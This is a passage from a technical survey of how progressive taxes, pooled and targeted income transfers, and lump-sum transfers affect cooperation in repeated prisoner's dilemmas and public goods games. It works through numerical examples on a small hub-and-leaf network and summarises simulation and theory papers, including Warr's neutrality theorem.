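The hub can still avoid part of this tax by spreading its cheating over several rounds if the leaves retaliate separately. It can cheat one leaf in the first round, a second in the next round and the last two in the third. It earns 14, 12 and 12, and then 4 a round. Only the first income is above the threshold, so it keeps 13, 12, 12 and then 4. Compared with cooperating, it gains 1 in the first round and loses 8 a round from the fourth round on. The hub therefore cooperates only if 8δ³/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.42, so the hub with a discount factor of 0.4 would cheat. The tax rate would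 have to rise to about 58 percent to stop it.

All the leaves can close this loophole by retaliating together. Without a tax, joint retaliation made no difference when the links were identical. Spagnolo attributes the corresponding result for firms to Bernheim and Whinston, who found that meeting the same rival in several identical markets does not help identical firms collude when their returns to scale are constant. Spagnolo shows that meeting in several markets always helps if firms value each extra unit of profit less than the last. A progressive tax can link a player's relationships in a similar way, because how much the player keeps from one relationship depends on what it earns in the others.

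The designer can also remove the advantage of staggering by taxing each link's income above 3 separately. The hub then earns 4 after tax from each link on which it cheats, whatever happens on the others. The table compares the schedules at a 50 percent rate.

| What the tax takes half of | Critical discount factor, leaf | Critical discount factor, hub | Tax when all cooperate: hub, each leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
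| All income | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6, 1.5 |
| Total income above 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 4.5, 0 |
| Total income above 3 per link | 0.33 | 0.42, or 0.33 if all leaves retaliate together | 0, 0 |
| Each link's income above 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0, 0 |

The more effective schedules require more information. A threshold on total income requires only each player's income, while a scaled threshold also requires the number of links and the normal income from cooperation on each. A tax on each link requires the income from that link. Since an income of 5 shows that the player has cheated a cooperating partner, a designer with this information could fine the cheat directly. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2023) models such a penalty, which applies only to the temptation payoff and can represent either a punishment or a tax. In the small network, a 20 percent penalty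 on the temptation payoff has the same effect on a leaf as a 50 percent tax on income above 3.

Players may also split or merge to reduce their tax. *Progressive and Merging-proof Taxation* (Ju and Moreno-Ternero, 2009) studies schedules under which taxpayers cannot gain by pooling their incomes, and shows that this property is closely related to progressivity. Under a single threshold of 3, the hub would pay nothing if it split into four players earning 3 each. Under a scaled threshold, merging can reduce tax. Two one-link players with incomes of 5 and 1 owe 1 between them, but if they merged into one player with an income of 6 and a threshold of 6, they would owe nothing. Players could also register sham links to raise their allowances. Requiring both players to confirm a link would stop one player from inventing it alone, but not two players who agree to invent it.

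### Taxing accumulated wealth

A progressive tax on wealth penalizes cooperation, although a designer may find it easier to observe what players own than what they earned in a round. Suppose two leaves save everything they earn. The one that cheats in the first round has 5, 6, 7 and 8 after successive rounds, while the one that cooperates has 3, 6, 9 and 12. From the third round on the cooperator is richer, so a tax on wealth above 6 takes more from it than from the cheat and makes cooperation harder to sustain.

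A proportional wealth tax is neutral if the game has the same chance of ending after every round and players care only about what they hold at the end. A unit saved in any round is then taxed the same number of times on average, so the tax scales early gains and later losses by the same factor.

People may not respond to taxes as standard theory predicts. *Redistribution, Growth, and Inequality* (Cartwright, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 648 participants in groups of four. In each round, participants chose how much of their money to put into a common project, which multiplied it by 1.5 and divided it equally. Their money at the end of a round became their budget for the next, so a tax on that amount was a wealth tax. Standard theory predicted either no contributions or that redistribution would hurt growth. However, in groups that began with unequal budgets (20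 and 40), a 50 percent tax lasting all 15 rounds reduced inequality and left final wealth similar to, or higher than, that of untaxed groups. Among the groups whose tax rate varied, people contributed more when it was 50 percent than when it was lower. The experimenters shared the revenue equally within each group, so the results reflect both the tax and the payments it funded.

### Players who dislike risk or work for their income

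Cooperation is easier to sustain, even without a tax, if players value each extra unit of income less the more they have. In Spagnolo's example, players value income as the logarithm of 1 plus income, which makes a leaf's critical discount factor (ln 6 − ln 4)/(ln 6 − ln 2) = 0.37. The hub's is again higher, at 0.46 if leaves retaliate separately, because its other three links cushion the loss of one. Spagnolo notes that operating in several separate markets similarly insures a firm against punishment.

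A proportional tax is no longer neutral for such players. A 50 percent rate raises the leaf's critical discount factor from 0.37 to 0.40, so a leaf with a discount factor of 0.38 would cooperate only without the tax. A 50 percent tax on income above 3 lowers the critical discount factor to 0.24.

The designer may not know how strongly players dislike risk. *Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) identifies the payoff changes that are certain to preserve cooperation among risk-averse players who can already sustain it. The payoff from mutual cooperation must not fall and the payoff from mutual defection must not rise, so cooperation may not survive if the tax is combined with a floor that raises the payoff from mutual defection. Lowering the temptation payoff is safe. A tax on a leaf's income above 3 lowers only the temptation payoff, while a proportional tax also reduces what cooperators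 earn.

Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado also add a proportional tax to their model of risk-averse players. The government loses part of the revenue and returns the rest in equal shares. If some tax rate makes voluntary payments just sustainable, the government should choose it, and that rate falls as inequality rises. If no rate does, the best tax rises with inequality. A government that ignored voluntary payments could therefore raise the tax in response to higher inequality when it should lower it.

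Effort matters because a tax office usually sees earnings but not the effort behind them. Suppose that a cooperating leaf earns 5 from a cooperating partner but spends effort worth 2, while a cheat earns 5 without effort. Their payoffs before tax are still 3 for the cooperator and 5 for the cheat. A 25 percent proportional tax on earnings leaves the cheat with 3.75, the cooperator with 3.75 − 2 = 1.75 and each member of a defecting pair with 0.75. The critical discount factor rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A 50 percent tax on earnings above 3 also gives 2/3, since the cheat and the cooperator owe the same tax. To restore the earlier results, the designer must let players deduct the value of the effort they spend on cooperating.

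Azacis and Collie (2017), in *Taxation and the sustainability of collusion*, found that the effect of taxes on collusion also depends on firms' costs. If each unit costs the same to make, replacing a fixed tax per unit sold with a tax on the value of sales does not change the critical discount factor, provided the collusive price stays the same. If costs rise with the square of output, the tax on value gives a lower critical discount factor in their two-firm model.

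Progressive taxes can also reduce the income there is to share. According to *Optimal Tax Progressivity*, by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, these taxes insure people against earnings risk but weaken incentives to work and acquire skills. In the small network, a leaf that earned more by working harder, without cheating anyone, would lose half of the extra income. *The Efficient Side of Progressive Income Taxation* (2000) finds that progressivity improves efficiency when people care about their income relative to others'. A progressive schedule is then necessary to keep their choice of working hours undistorted, although it should be less progressive where pre-tax incomes are more unequal.

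### Players who copy

A 50 percent tax on income above 3 gives imitators less reason to copy a cooperative hub. If two of the hub's leaves also cooperate, the tax cuts the hub's income from 6 to 4.5 and each defecting leaf's from 5 to 4, so the hub's lead falls from 1 to 0.5. A 100 percent tax leaves both with 3, and imitators then have no reason to copy the hub. With a scaled threshold, a 50 percent tax leaves the hub with all of its 6 and each defector with 4, which doubles the hub's original lead to 2.

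Even a proportional tax affects players whose probability of copying depends on the income gap. Under the rule Pinheiro and Santos used, with β = 1, a defecting leaf that compares itself with the hub copies it with probability 0.73 before tax and 0.62 after a 50 percent proportional tax. The probability is 0.88 under the scaled threshold.

Simulations also suggest that moderate taxes can help cooperation and heavy ones can hurt it. *Reducing the Heterogeneity of Payoffs* (2009) reports that regulating incomes moderately greatly increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but regulating them too strongly suppressed it again. Taylor, Chen and Iwasa (2007), in *Cooperation maintained by fitness adjustment*, analyse a related levy, an extra cost in each generation for players who do better than average. Spreading the revenue widely can also reduce cooperation when players imitate one another.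 *Effects of income redistribution on the evolution of cooperation* (2016) simulates a game in which neighbours contribute to shared projects, and reports that cooperation declined slowly as global redistribution of income increased, then collapsed past a critical point.

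## Choosing who receives the revenue

The schedules above work by reducing what a cheater keeps, regardless of what the victim loses. If the revenue instead goes to each taxpayer's partners, every player has a stake in its partners' incomes. A player who cheats a partner then bears part of the harm, because the partner earns less and pays less tax, leaving less revenue for the cheater. A proportional tax can then make cooperation easier to sustain, although it leaves the critical discount factor unchanged when the designer keeps the revenue.

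### A pool of two

Suppose the two players on a link each pay a share t of their income into a pool and split the pool equally. A player who earns x while its partner earns y ends up with

(1 − t)x + t(x + y)/2 = (1 − t/2)x + (t/2)y.

The row player's payoffs are now as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 2.5t |
| **Defect** | 5 − 2.5t | 1 |

Cheating a cooperator adds 2 to a player's own income and takes 3 from its partner's. At t = 0.8 the cheat keeps 60 percent of its gain and bears 40 percent of its partner's loss, and both amounts are 1.2. Cooperation is therefore a best reply to cooperation when t is at least 0.8. It is a best reply to defection when t is at least 0.4, where 2.5t reaches 1. Above t = 0.8, a player does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, even in a single round, so it no longer needs to be patient or to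 guess what its partner will do.

Between 0.4 and 0.8, players still need a threat to deter cheating, but GRIM no longer provides a credible one. At t = 0.6, two players who defect forever get 1 each, and either would get 1.5 by going back to cooperation alone. A credible punishment is for the cheat to cooperate from then on while its victim defects. Neither would want to depart from this, since the cheat gets 2.5t instead of 1 and the victim gets 5 − 2.5t instead of 3. No harsher punishment exists, because a player can always secure 2.5t by cooperating. Steady cooperation then pays if

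3/(1 − δ) ≥ (5 − 2.5t) + 2.5tδ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 2.5t − δ(5 − 5t), so the critical discount factor is

δ ≥ (2 − 2.5t)/(5 − 5t).

At tax rates t of 0.4 or less, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, GRIM can still sustain cooperation, and the critical discount factor is (2 − 2.5t)/(4 − 2.5t).

| Tax rate t | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical discount factor | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |

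A designer who kept using the GRIM formula at t = 0.6 would get 0.20 and would wrongly expect players with a discount factor of 0.22 to cooperate. Under the new punishment at t = 0.6, the victim earns 3.5 a round while it punishes, more than the 3 it earned from cooperation, so each player would prefer to be the one cheated. If the players can disagree about who defected first, the threat of this punishment may cause disputes.

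A rate of 27 percent is enough to sustain cooperation among players with a discount factor of 0.4. If each of the hub's four links has its own pool, the same rate works for the hub and the leaves. While everyone cooperates, both players on a link earn 3 from it, so the pools transfer no money on balance. The hub still receives 12 and each leaf 3, so the tax supports cooperation without reducing inequality.

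### Larger pools

Now let N players pay into one pool and divide it equally. Each keeps 1 − t + t/N of its own income and receives t/N of everyone else's. Cheating a cooperative partner in the same pool gains 2 and costs the partner 3, so cooperation is a best reply if

2(1 − t + t/N) ≤ 3t/N.

This simplifies to 2N ≤ t(2N + 1), or t ≥ 2N/(2N + 1). The minimum rate is 0.8 for two players, 0.91 for five and 0.995 for a hundred. A similar calculation for a defecting partner shows that mutual defection stops being an equilibrium above t = N/(N + 3), which is 0.4 for two players and 0.625 for five. The partner loses just as much in a larger pool, but the cheat bears a smaller share of the loss. In a pool of a hundred, the partner's loss of 3 reduces the cheat's payoff by at most 0.03.

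Patience lowers these rates, though pool size still matters. While GRIM works, the critical discount factor in a pool of N is

[2(1 − t) − t/N] / [4(1 − t) + 3t/N].

Players with a discount factor of 0.4 therefore need a tax rate of 0.4N/(0.4N + 2.2), where N is the number of players. This is 27 percent for a pair, 48 percent for five players and 95 percent for a hundred.

A larger pool does reduce inequality. If the hub and its leaves all share one pool at a 48 percent tax rate and everyone cooperates, the hub gets about 8.6 and each leaf about 3.9. At 91 percent, the hub gets about 5.5 and each leaf about 4.6. A designer who wants both cooperation and less inequality could combine a pool on each link with a smaller general pool for all five. The general pool would not weaken the incentive to cooperate, since cheating lowers total income and therefore the cheat's own payment from that pool.

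### Paying the revenue only to others

When tax revenue is pooled, each taxpayer gets some of its own tax back. In *Achieving an Efficient and Fair Equilibrium Through Taxation*, Gao and Huang (2017) instead divide each player's tax equally among the other N − 1 players. They recommend a tax rate of (N − 1)/N if the scheme pays out exactly what it collects. Each player then keeps 1/N of its own income and receives 1/N of everyone else's, so it gains exactly when the group's total income rises.

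The two arrangements can be compared by the share of a player's income that ends up with others. In a pool, that share is t(N − 1)/N.

| Players sharing | Pool rate, discount factor 0.4 | Pool rate at which cooperation is a best reply | Share this gives to others | Gao's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

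Gao's rate is higher because it has to work in every game with a single round and known payoffs. It is equivalent to pooling all income, and the paper proves that no other rate produces an efficient equilibrium in all of these games. A designer who knows the payoffs of a particular prisoner's dilemma can set a lower rate.

"Efficient" here means that total income is as high as possible, which need not mean that everyone cooperates. With the earlier temptation payoff of 7, total income is highest when one player exploits the other, so under Gao's rule one of them would defect and each would end up with 3.5. The theorem also shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and there may be worse ones. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Sharing their incomes equally changes none of these payoffs, so both choosing B remains an equilibrium.

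Gao's rule need not equalise incomes. It taxes the difference between a player's income and a personal exemption, and a player whose income is below its exemption receives money. The exemptions change how much each player ends up with but not what it gains by acting differently. In the small network, Gao's rate is 80 percent. With equal exemptions, everyone gets 24/5 = 4.8 when all cooperate. With exemptions of 12 for the hub and 3 for each leaf, incomes stay at 12 and 3 when all cooperate, and nobody pays anything. In both cases, a leaf that cheats reduces total income from 24 to 23 and loses 0.2 itself.

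### Paying the partners who matter

When a tax is shared across a whole group, much of it goes to people whose behaviour does not affect the taxpayer. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let players commit in advance to pay each other shares of their income, and calculate the largest share each can keep if cooperation must be the best choice whatever the others do. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player 1 and cooperating gives its partner 3, so two players can each keep up to three quarters of their income. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they can keep up to 60 percent, the same share as in the pool of two at t = 0.8.

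If all n players share equally with everyone else, each can keep only 3/(n + 2) of its income, which is 43 percent for five players and 3 percent for a hundred. Targeted payments can let them keep much more, depending on how the network connects them.

- In a ring where each player's income depends on one neighbour's behaviour, each can keep three quarters however long the ring is, by paying the other quarter to that neighbour.
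- If everyone affects everyone, but influence halves with each step around a circle, the share falls towards 3/7 and no lower. Each player pays only its two nearest neighbours.
- If everyone affects everyone equally, targeting does not help.
- A player who is linked to all the others, while they are linked only to it, can also keep no more than 3/(n + 2).

In their short summary, *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) conclude that the best-connected player may be the limiting factor.

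In the small network, a leaf that keeps a share s of its own income and receives a share h of the hub's will cooperate if 2s ≤ 3h. The hub has to give h to each of four leaves, so if it also keeps s for itself, 4h = 1 − s. It can therefore keep at most s = 3/11 of its total income, or 27 percent, with h = 2/11 going to each leaf. With a separate pool on each link, it could keep 60 percent of what it earns on that link, because each leaf would receive a share only of the income that its own behaviour affects.

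The leaves must also give up 8/11 of their incomes to remain willing to cooperate, but the hub needs only 2/11 of each leaf's income. The designer can choose who receives the other 6/11. If the leaves pay all 8/11 to the hub, then under full cooperation the hub ends up with 36/11 + 96/11 = 12 and each leaf with 9/11 + 24/11 = 3, exactly as without transfers. If each leaf divides the 8/11 equally among the other four players, the hub ends up with 5.5 and each leaf with 4.6. Both arrangements sustain the leaves' cooperation equally well and differ mainly in how they distribute income.

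Willis and colleagues find a similar surplus when one of two partners earns three times as much as the other. Under cooperation the partners earn 9 and 3. The richer player must give up half its income before it will cooperate, but its partner needs only one eighteenth of the richer player's income to cooperate too. If the partner also receives the rest of what the richer player gives up, both end up with 6. Willis and colleagues suggest a neutral party could instead distribute the surplus as a bonus to players who cooperated, which would require someone to identify them.

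Finding the smallest sufficient payments is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. But the number of conditions doubles with each added player, and the solving time rose from 0.02 seconds for eight players to 86 seconds for seventeen. For a large network, a designer would have to use its structure, as in the ring, or work with one neighbourhood at a time.

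Paying out more than the minimum can also reduce total rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained seven software agents to harvest apples that regrow only if the agents leave some behind. Total rewards were highest when each agent kept 29 percent of its own reward, twice the 14 percent it would keep under equal sharing. According to *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test games for learning agents, full sharing gives weaker results because agents struggle to tell which of their own actions earned a reward, and because some do nothing and live off the others.

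### Sharing with neighbours when players copy

Pools on links and targeted payments work by changing what a calculating player expects to gain. Pinheiro and Santos asked whether sharing with neighbours also helps when agents only copy one another. Their agents play a one-round prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour, then pay a fraction α of any income above a threshold θ to a set of beneficiaries that never includes the payer. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, a temptation T between 1 and 2, and S = 1 − T, so an exploited cooperator gets a negative payoff.

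For two agents who pay each other, the outcome needs no simulation. When both act alike, their taxes cancel. When one exploits the other, it pays α(T − θ) to its victim. Defection stops paying if T − α(T − θ) < 1, so the critical tax rate is

α* = (T − 1)/(T − θ).

With T = 1.5, the rate is 33 percent at a threshold of 0, 50 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 1. Above this rate, cooperation is the better choice against both cooperators and defectors. The switch happens at the same rate in both cases because T + S = R + P in these payoffs. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two sums differ (5 and 4), so the pool of two has an intermediate range of rates between 0.4 and 0.8.

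The formula also implies that a leaf's threshold should be lower than its cooperative income of 3, the level recommended earlier. When partners pay their taxes to each other, cooperators get their tax back, so a lower threshold doesn't reduce their income and taxes more of a cheat's income. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a threshold of θ, the critical rate is 2/(5 − θ), which is 40 percent with no threshold and 100 percent with a threshold of 3.

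Pinheiro and Santos then simulated 1,000 agents with an average of four neighbours each, both on networks where every agent had the same number of links and on scale-free networks. They generated 20 networks of each type and ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Each run began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, placed at random, and lasted 2.5 million imitation steps.

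When each agent's tax went to its direct neighbours, cooperation spread in conditions where defectors otherwise took over. Stronger temptation required a higher tax. On scale-free networks, some tax rate produced full cooperation at every level of temptation, while networks in which every agent had the same number of links needed higher rates. At a fixed rate of 50 percent, lowering the tax threshold widened the range of temptations at which cooperation could survive. Splitting the tax schedule into three, four or five brackets made little difference.

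To test whether it mattered who received the revenue, they replaced the neighbours with the same number of randomly chosen agents. At a tax rate of 90 percent and a threshold of 0.5, cooperation fell drastically on both types of network. It also fell when they extended the revenue to everyone within two, three or four links. The extension changes both the number of recipients and their distance, so the random assignment is better evidence that proximity matters.

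The small network illustrates why proximity matters to imitators. Suppose the hub cooperates but three of its leaves defect, and a 50 percent tax applies to all income.

| | Hub | Cooperating leaf | Each defecting leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Tax goes to the payer's neighbours | 10.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Tax goes to all five players equally | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Without the tax, the hub copies the defecting leaves. If the leaves' tax goes to the hub, the hub becomes the richest player and the defecting leaves copy it. If the tax is split equally among all five players, the gap between the hub and the defectors halves, but the defectors remain ahead. Sharing with neighbours would not help if the hub defected, because a defecting hub is richer than its leaves with or without the tax, so they would copy it.

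Sharing also took time to work. Where cooperation won, the population could need ten times as many generations to settle on a single behaviour. Delays were longest near the boundary between settings where cooperators won and settings where defectors won, and a tax above the bare minimum shortened them. The steep fall in income variance described earlier required both a high threshold and a high rate. Because a high threshold also makes cooperation harder to establish, the designer cannot choose it for its effect on inequality alone.

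### Sharing within a group or across a population

Pei, Wang and Du (2016), in *Effects of income redistribution on the evolution of cooperation*, found the same contrast in a public goods game, in which contributions to a common pot are multiplied and shared equally among the group. They placed 10,000 players on a grid. Each player belonged to five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours, and contributed either 1 to every group or nothing.

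In the local version, players paid a share of what they earned in each group back to that group. Cooperation rose steadily with the share. When players pooled everything, the population could reach full cooperation even though a contribution of 1 returned only 0.35 to each member. In the global version, players paid a share of their total earnings to the entire population, which produced the collapse of cooperation described earlier.

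Within a group, a defector always earns 1 more than a contributor. Local sharing at a share p reduces that gap to 1 − p but preserves the differences between groups. Groups with more contributors are richer, so players near them see contributors doing well. Global sharing pays everyone the same amount, so the payment doesn't affect the differences between players' incomes. Like a proportional tax whose revenue disappears, global sharing shrinks all income gaps, including the advantage that clusters of contributors have over the defectors around them.

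Pei and colleagues also found that when contributions earned a higher return, the population could redistribute a larger share globally before cooperation collapsed, though the collapse was also faster.

Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden and his co-authors studied the local kind of sharing without a network. In Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues (2020), *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons*, each player keeps a share ζ of its net earnings and the group divides the rest equally. A group has k + 1 members, and a synergy factor r multiplies the contributions. Contributing 1 brings a player back r/(k + 1) directly. With sharing, it pays to contribute if

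r > ζk + 1.

In a group of five, contributions must grow more than fivefold if players keep everything (ζ = 1), more than threefold if they keep half, and by any amount if they share everything. Simulated evolution confirmed the formula. For each setting, the researchers ran 100 populations for 100,000 generations. Players inherited a probability of contributing, which could mutate, and their earnings determined how many offspring they had. When players could also pay to fine defectors, effective fines reduced the synergy that cooperation needed. But the fines also reduced the income that the group had to share, so cooperators bore part of the cost.

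The scheme must deduct contributions before sharing, because all members receive the same amount from the pot whether or not they contributed. If they pooled only those receipts, each would get back what it paid in and the incentive to free-ride would not change. As with the tax on effort, the designer must be able to observe what cooperation cost each player.

Hintze and colleagues suggest that a "conditional basic income", linked to a country's economic output, could work in the same way. Under their formula, however, the required tax can rise steeply with group size. With r = 3, members of a group of five can keep half their earnings, but those in a group of 101 can keep only 2 percent. The tax need not rise this way for goods such as street lighting, which more people can use without leaving less for others. If each contribution of 1 returned 0.6 to every member regardless of group size,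 a tax of just over 50 percent would be enough for any group of five or more. The case for sharing across a whole country therefore depends on the kind of good its members contribute to.

### Imitation and compulsion

These results assume that players copy others, that nobody can refuse the payments, or both. Imitation matters because a tax can make cooperation the most copied behaviour without making it the most profitable choice. Under the 50 percent tax that goes to neighbours, a leaf keeps half of its own income and receives an eighth of the hub's. If it cheats a cooperative hub, it gains 2 × 1/2 = 1 from its own income and loses 3 × 1/8, or about 0.4, from its share of the hub's. A leaf that maximises its own payoff would therefore cheat in a single round.

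The hub, which receives half of each leaf's income, would rather cooperate even with a leaf that defects. By defecting it would gain 1 × 1/2 and lose 4 × 1/2, so it cannot credibly threaten to stop cooperating. If all four leaves defect, each ends up with 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get by all cooperating. The tax has replaced the dilemma on each link with one among the leaves. Leaves that imitate avoid this dilemma because they see the hub earning 10 and copy its cooperation.

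A scheme can also lead calculating players to cooperate but imitators to defect. In a pool of two at t = 0.9, a calculating player always cooperates. But when one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 2.25 and the defector 2.75, so if the two copied whoever earned more, both would end up defecting. A designer who does not know which kind of player a network contains would need a scheme that leads both kinds to cooperate.

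The simulations of copying players also make payment compulsory. Agents in Pinheiro and Santos's model cannot leave the scheme, and players on Pei and colleagues' grid must pay whenever their income is positive. Hintze and colleagues either assume or force sharing. Payment into the pools above is compulsory too. At t = 0.8 a cheat must hand over 2 of the 5 it took, and if it could refuse, it would be as tempted to cheat as it was without the tax. Pinheiro and Santos defend compulsion with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose the rules of their society without knowing their own position in it. They argue that agents behind the veil would choose the scheme because it raises average income. But a hub already knows its position and may prefer to opt out.

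Rational players might sign up voluntarily if they expected cooperation to fail otherwise, but someone would still have to enforce the agreement. Willis and colleagues assume binding contracts. Dubey and Sahi (2024), in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, study payments that depend on a game's outcome and assume that a court enforces them, because no one would pay voluntarily.

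They also warn that payments owed only if someone deviates can support almost any outcome as an equilibrium. They therefore accept only equilibria in which the agreed payments are made, because they think players will find those more credible. A pool of two fails this requirement because there is no net payment while both players cooperate. To make the threat believable, a designer could collect the full tax every round and then return it, so that players see the scheme working before anyone cheats.

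## Checking whether a lump-sum transfer changes anything

Unlike the taxes above, which depend on what players earn, a lump-sum transfer is a fixed sum that a player pays or receives whatever it does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it adds the same amount to every payoff, so it cancels out of the critical discount factor. A leaf that receives 1 a round has a critical discount factor of (6 − 4)/(6 − 2), which is still 1/2. The transfer does matter if the leaf dislikes risk. In Spagnolo's logarithmic example, it raises the leaf's critical discount factor from 0.37 to 0.40, because the hub's retaliation hurts a better-off leaf less.

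A lump-sum transfer also changes nothing in a large class of games where players choose how much to contribute to a shared project, even though a richer player can afford to give more.

### The neutrality theorem

Suppose two players have incomes of 10 and 8. Each divides its income between private consumption x and a contribution g to a public good. Each player's utility is ln(x) + ln(G), where G is the total contributed. Contributing slightly more lowers a player's utility by 1/x per unit through lost consumption and raises it by 1/G per unit through the public good, so a contributor gives until x = G. Total income then equals two private consumptions of G plus the public good itself, so 18 = 3G and G = 6. The richer player contributes 4 and the poorer 2.

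A transfer of 1 from the richer player to the poorer leaves both with 9. Total income is still 18, and G is still 6. Each player now contributes 3 and still consumes 6 privately. The richer player contributes 1 less than before and the poorer 1 more, which exactly offsets the transfer.

Warr (1983), in *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income*, proved that this holds for players with different tastes too. At given prices, a contributor's private consumption depends only on G, through some function f_i(G). Adding up all the budgets gives

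total income = f_1(G) + f_2(G) + … + G.

Individual incomes no longer appear in the equation, so G can depend only on their sum, which a lump-sum transfer leaves unchanged. Because G does not change, neither does anyone's private consumption. The argument needs four premises.

1. The transfers add up to zero, and nobody's income depends on how the game goes.
2. There is one public good, and everyone benefits from the same total.
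3. Each player takes the others' contributions and all prices as given.
4. Everyone whose income changes was already contributing, and nobody loses more than it contributed.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that the equilibrium exists and is unique under weak assumptions. It is unique if players would spend part of any extra income on each good, as they do in the example. Without uniqueness, a transfer might move the players from one equilibrium to another. The paper also shows that larger transfers do change the amount provided, because they change who contributes.

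The fourth premise sets the range within which transfers are neutral. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley 1996) shows this for two players. In the example, the designer can take up to 4 from the richer player or up to 2 from the poorer, so any division of the 18 that leaves each player with at least 6 gives the same result.

Within that range, players already consume equal amounts, so redistribution does not reduce inequality in consumption. With incomes of 10 and 8, both players already consume 6 privately and enjoy a public good of 6. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove that contributors with the same preferences always end up equally well off.

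The theorem also implies that public spending completely displaces private giving. If a government taxes each player 1 and spends the 2 on the public good, the players cut their contributions from 4 and 2 to 3 and 1, and G stays at 6. According to evidence cited in *On the private provision of public goods on networks* (Allouch, 2015), real displacement is significantly smaller. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports that, in the laboratory, unexpected redistribution within groups did not affect total contributions, whether it made incomes more equal or less, but individuals adjusted by less than the theorem predicts. The total can stay the same when donors and recipients both adjust too little, so an unchanged total does not show that every player is as well off as before.

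### When a premise fails

Suppose the incomes are 15 and 3. If both players contributed, G would again be 6, but the poorer player cannot consume 6 out of an income of 3. It contributes nothing, and the richer player splits its 15 equally between consumption and contribution, so G = 7.5. Moving 1 from the richer to the poorer now lowers G to 7, because the richer player gives half a unit less and the poorer keeps everything it receives. The poorer player still gains overall, since it consumes 4 instead of 3.

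Inequality can increase the supply of a public good. Ley, and Faias and colleagues, both describe a 1997 result by Itaya, de Meza and Myles that total utility rises if the designer goes slightly beyond the range in which transfers change nothing and makes the poorer player too poor to contribute. Moving the split from 12 and 6 to 13 and 5 raises the supply of the good, G, from 6 to 6.5 and the sum of utilities from 7.17 to 7.22. But the poorer player loses, so a designer who cares most about the worst-off would reject the transfer.

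With more players, everyone can gain from a transfer to the rich, a finding Faias and colleagues credit to Cornes and Sandler. Suppose one player has 12 and four others have 4 each. Only the rich player contributes, and the public good G is 6. If each of the others gives the rich player 0.5, the rich player has 14 and G rises to 7. Each poorer player consumes 0.5 less privately, but its utility rises from ln 24 to ln 24.5. None of them would do this alone, because a single gift of 0.5 raises G by only 0.25. Such cases may be common, since Andreoni found in 1988 that in large groups only the richest contribute.

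Neutrality also depends on the other premises. Warr's derivation does not extend directly to cases where individuals voluntarily fund two or more public goods. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, neutrality fails if contributors take into account their own effect on the relative prices of private goods, even when the contributors are identical. Barbieri and Malueg study contributors with private information and find that a unit of public spending can displace less than, exactly, or more than one unit of private giving.

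The theorem also describes players who give less when others give more. *Network Games, Peer Effect and Neutral Transfers* (Henry, 2021) models players who give more when their neighbours do, up to the limit of their income. In one version, a player wants to contribute half its income plus half its neighbours' average contribution. Two players with incomes of 10 and 8 then contribute 9 and 8, with the poorer one limited by its income. If the same transfer of 1 that was neutral before gives each an income of 9, both contribute everything, and the total rises from 17 to 18.

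Where a lump-sum transfer is neutral, a designer can instead make contributing cheaper. Faias and colleagues cite Varian's 1994 finding that two contributors can both gain if each subsidises the other's contributions.

### Players who benefit only from their neighbours

When farmers try a new crop, their neighbours learn from it, but farmers in the next province do not. Allouch modelled such cases by putting the contribution game on a network. Each player benefits only from its own contribution and those of its direct neighbours. Below, "local public good" means the sum of these contributions.

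Take three players in a line, with incomes of 6, 8 and 6 and the same logarithmic utility as before. A contributor still gives until its private consumption equals its local public good, so it contributes half the difference between its income and its neighbours' total contributions. Everyone therefore contributes 2, which leaves each end player with 4 units of each good and the middle player with 6 of each. The table shows what happens when 1 unit of income moves.

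| Transfer of 1 | Incomes | Contributions | Total | Private consumption, equal to local public good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 8, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 4, 6, 4 |
| First end to other end | 5, 8, 7 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 6 | 3.5, 6, 4.5 |
| Middle to first end | 7, 7, 6 | 3.25, 0.5, 2.75 | 6.5 | 3.75, 6.5, 3.25 |
| First end to middle | 5, 9, 6 | 0.75, 3.5, 1.25 | 5.5 | 4.25, 5.5, 4.75 |

A transfer from one end to the other leaves total contributions at 6 but changes who is better off. The recipient contributes more, but the donor doesn't benefit from the increase because the two are not neighbours.

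A transfer from the middle player to an end player raises the total to 6.5, but it helps the donor and hurts the recipient. The recipient contributes 1.25 more, which benefits the middle player, and the middle player cuts its own contribution by 1.5. The recipient's extra 1.25 does not make up for that loss. Allouch and King (2021), in *Welfare targeting in networks*, call such outcomes paradoxical and describe which networks and transfers produce them.

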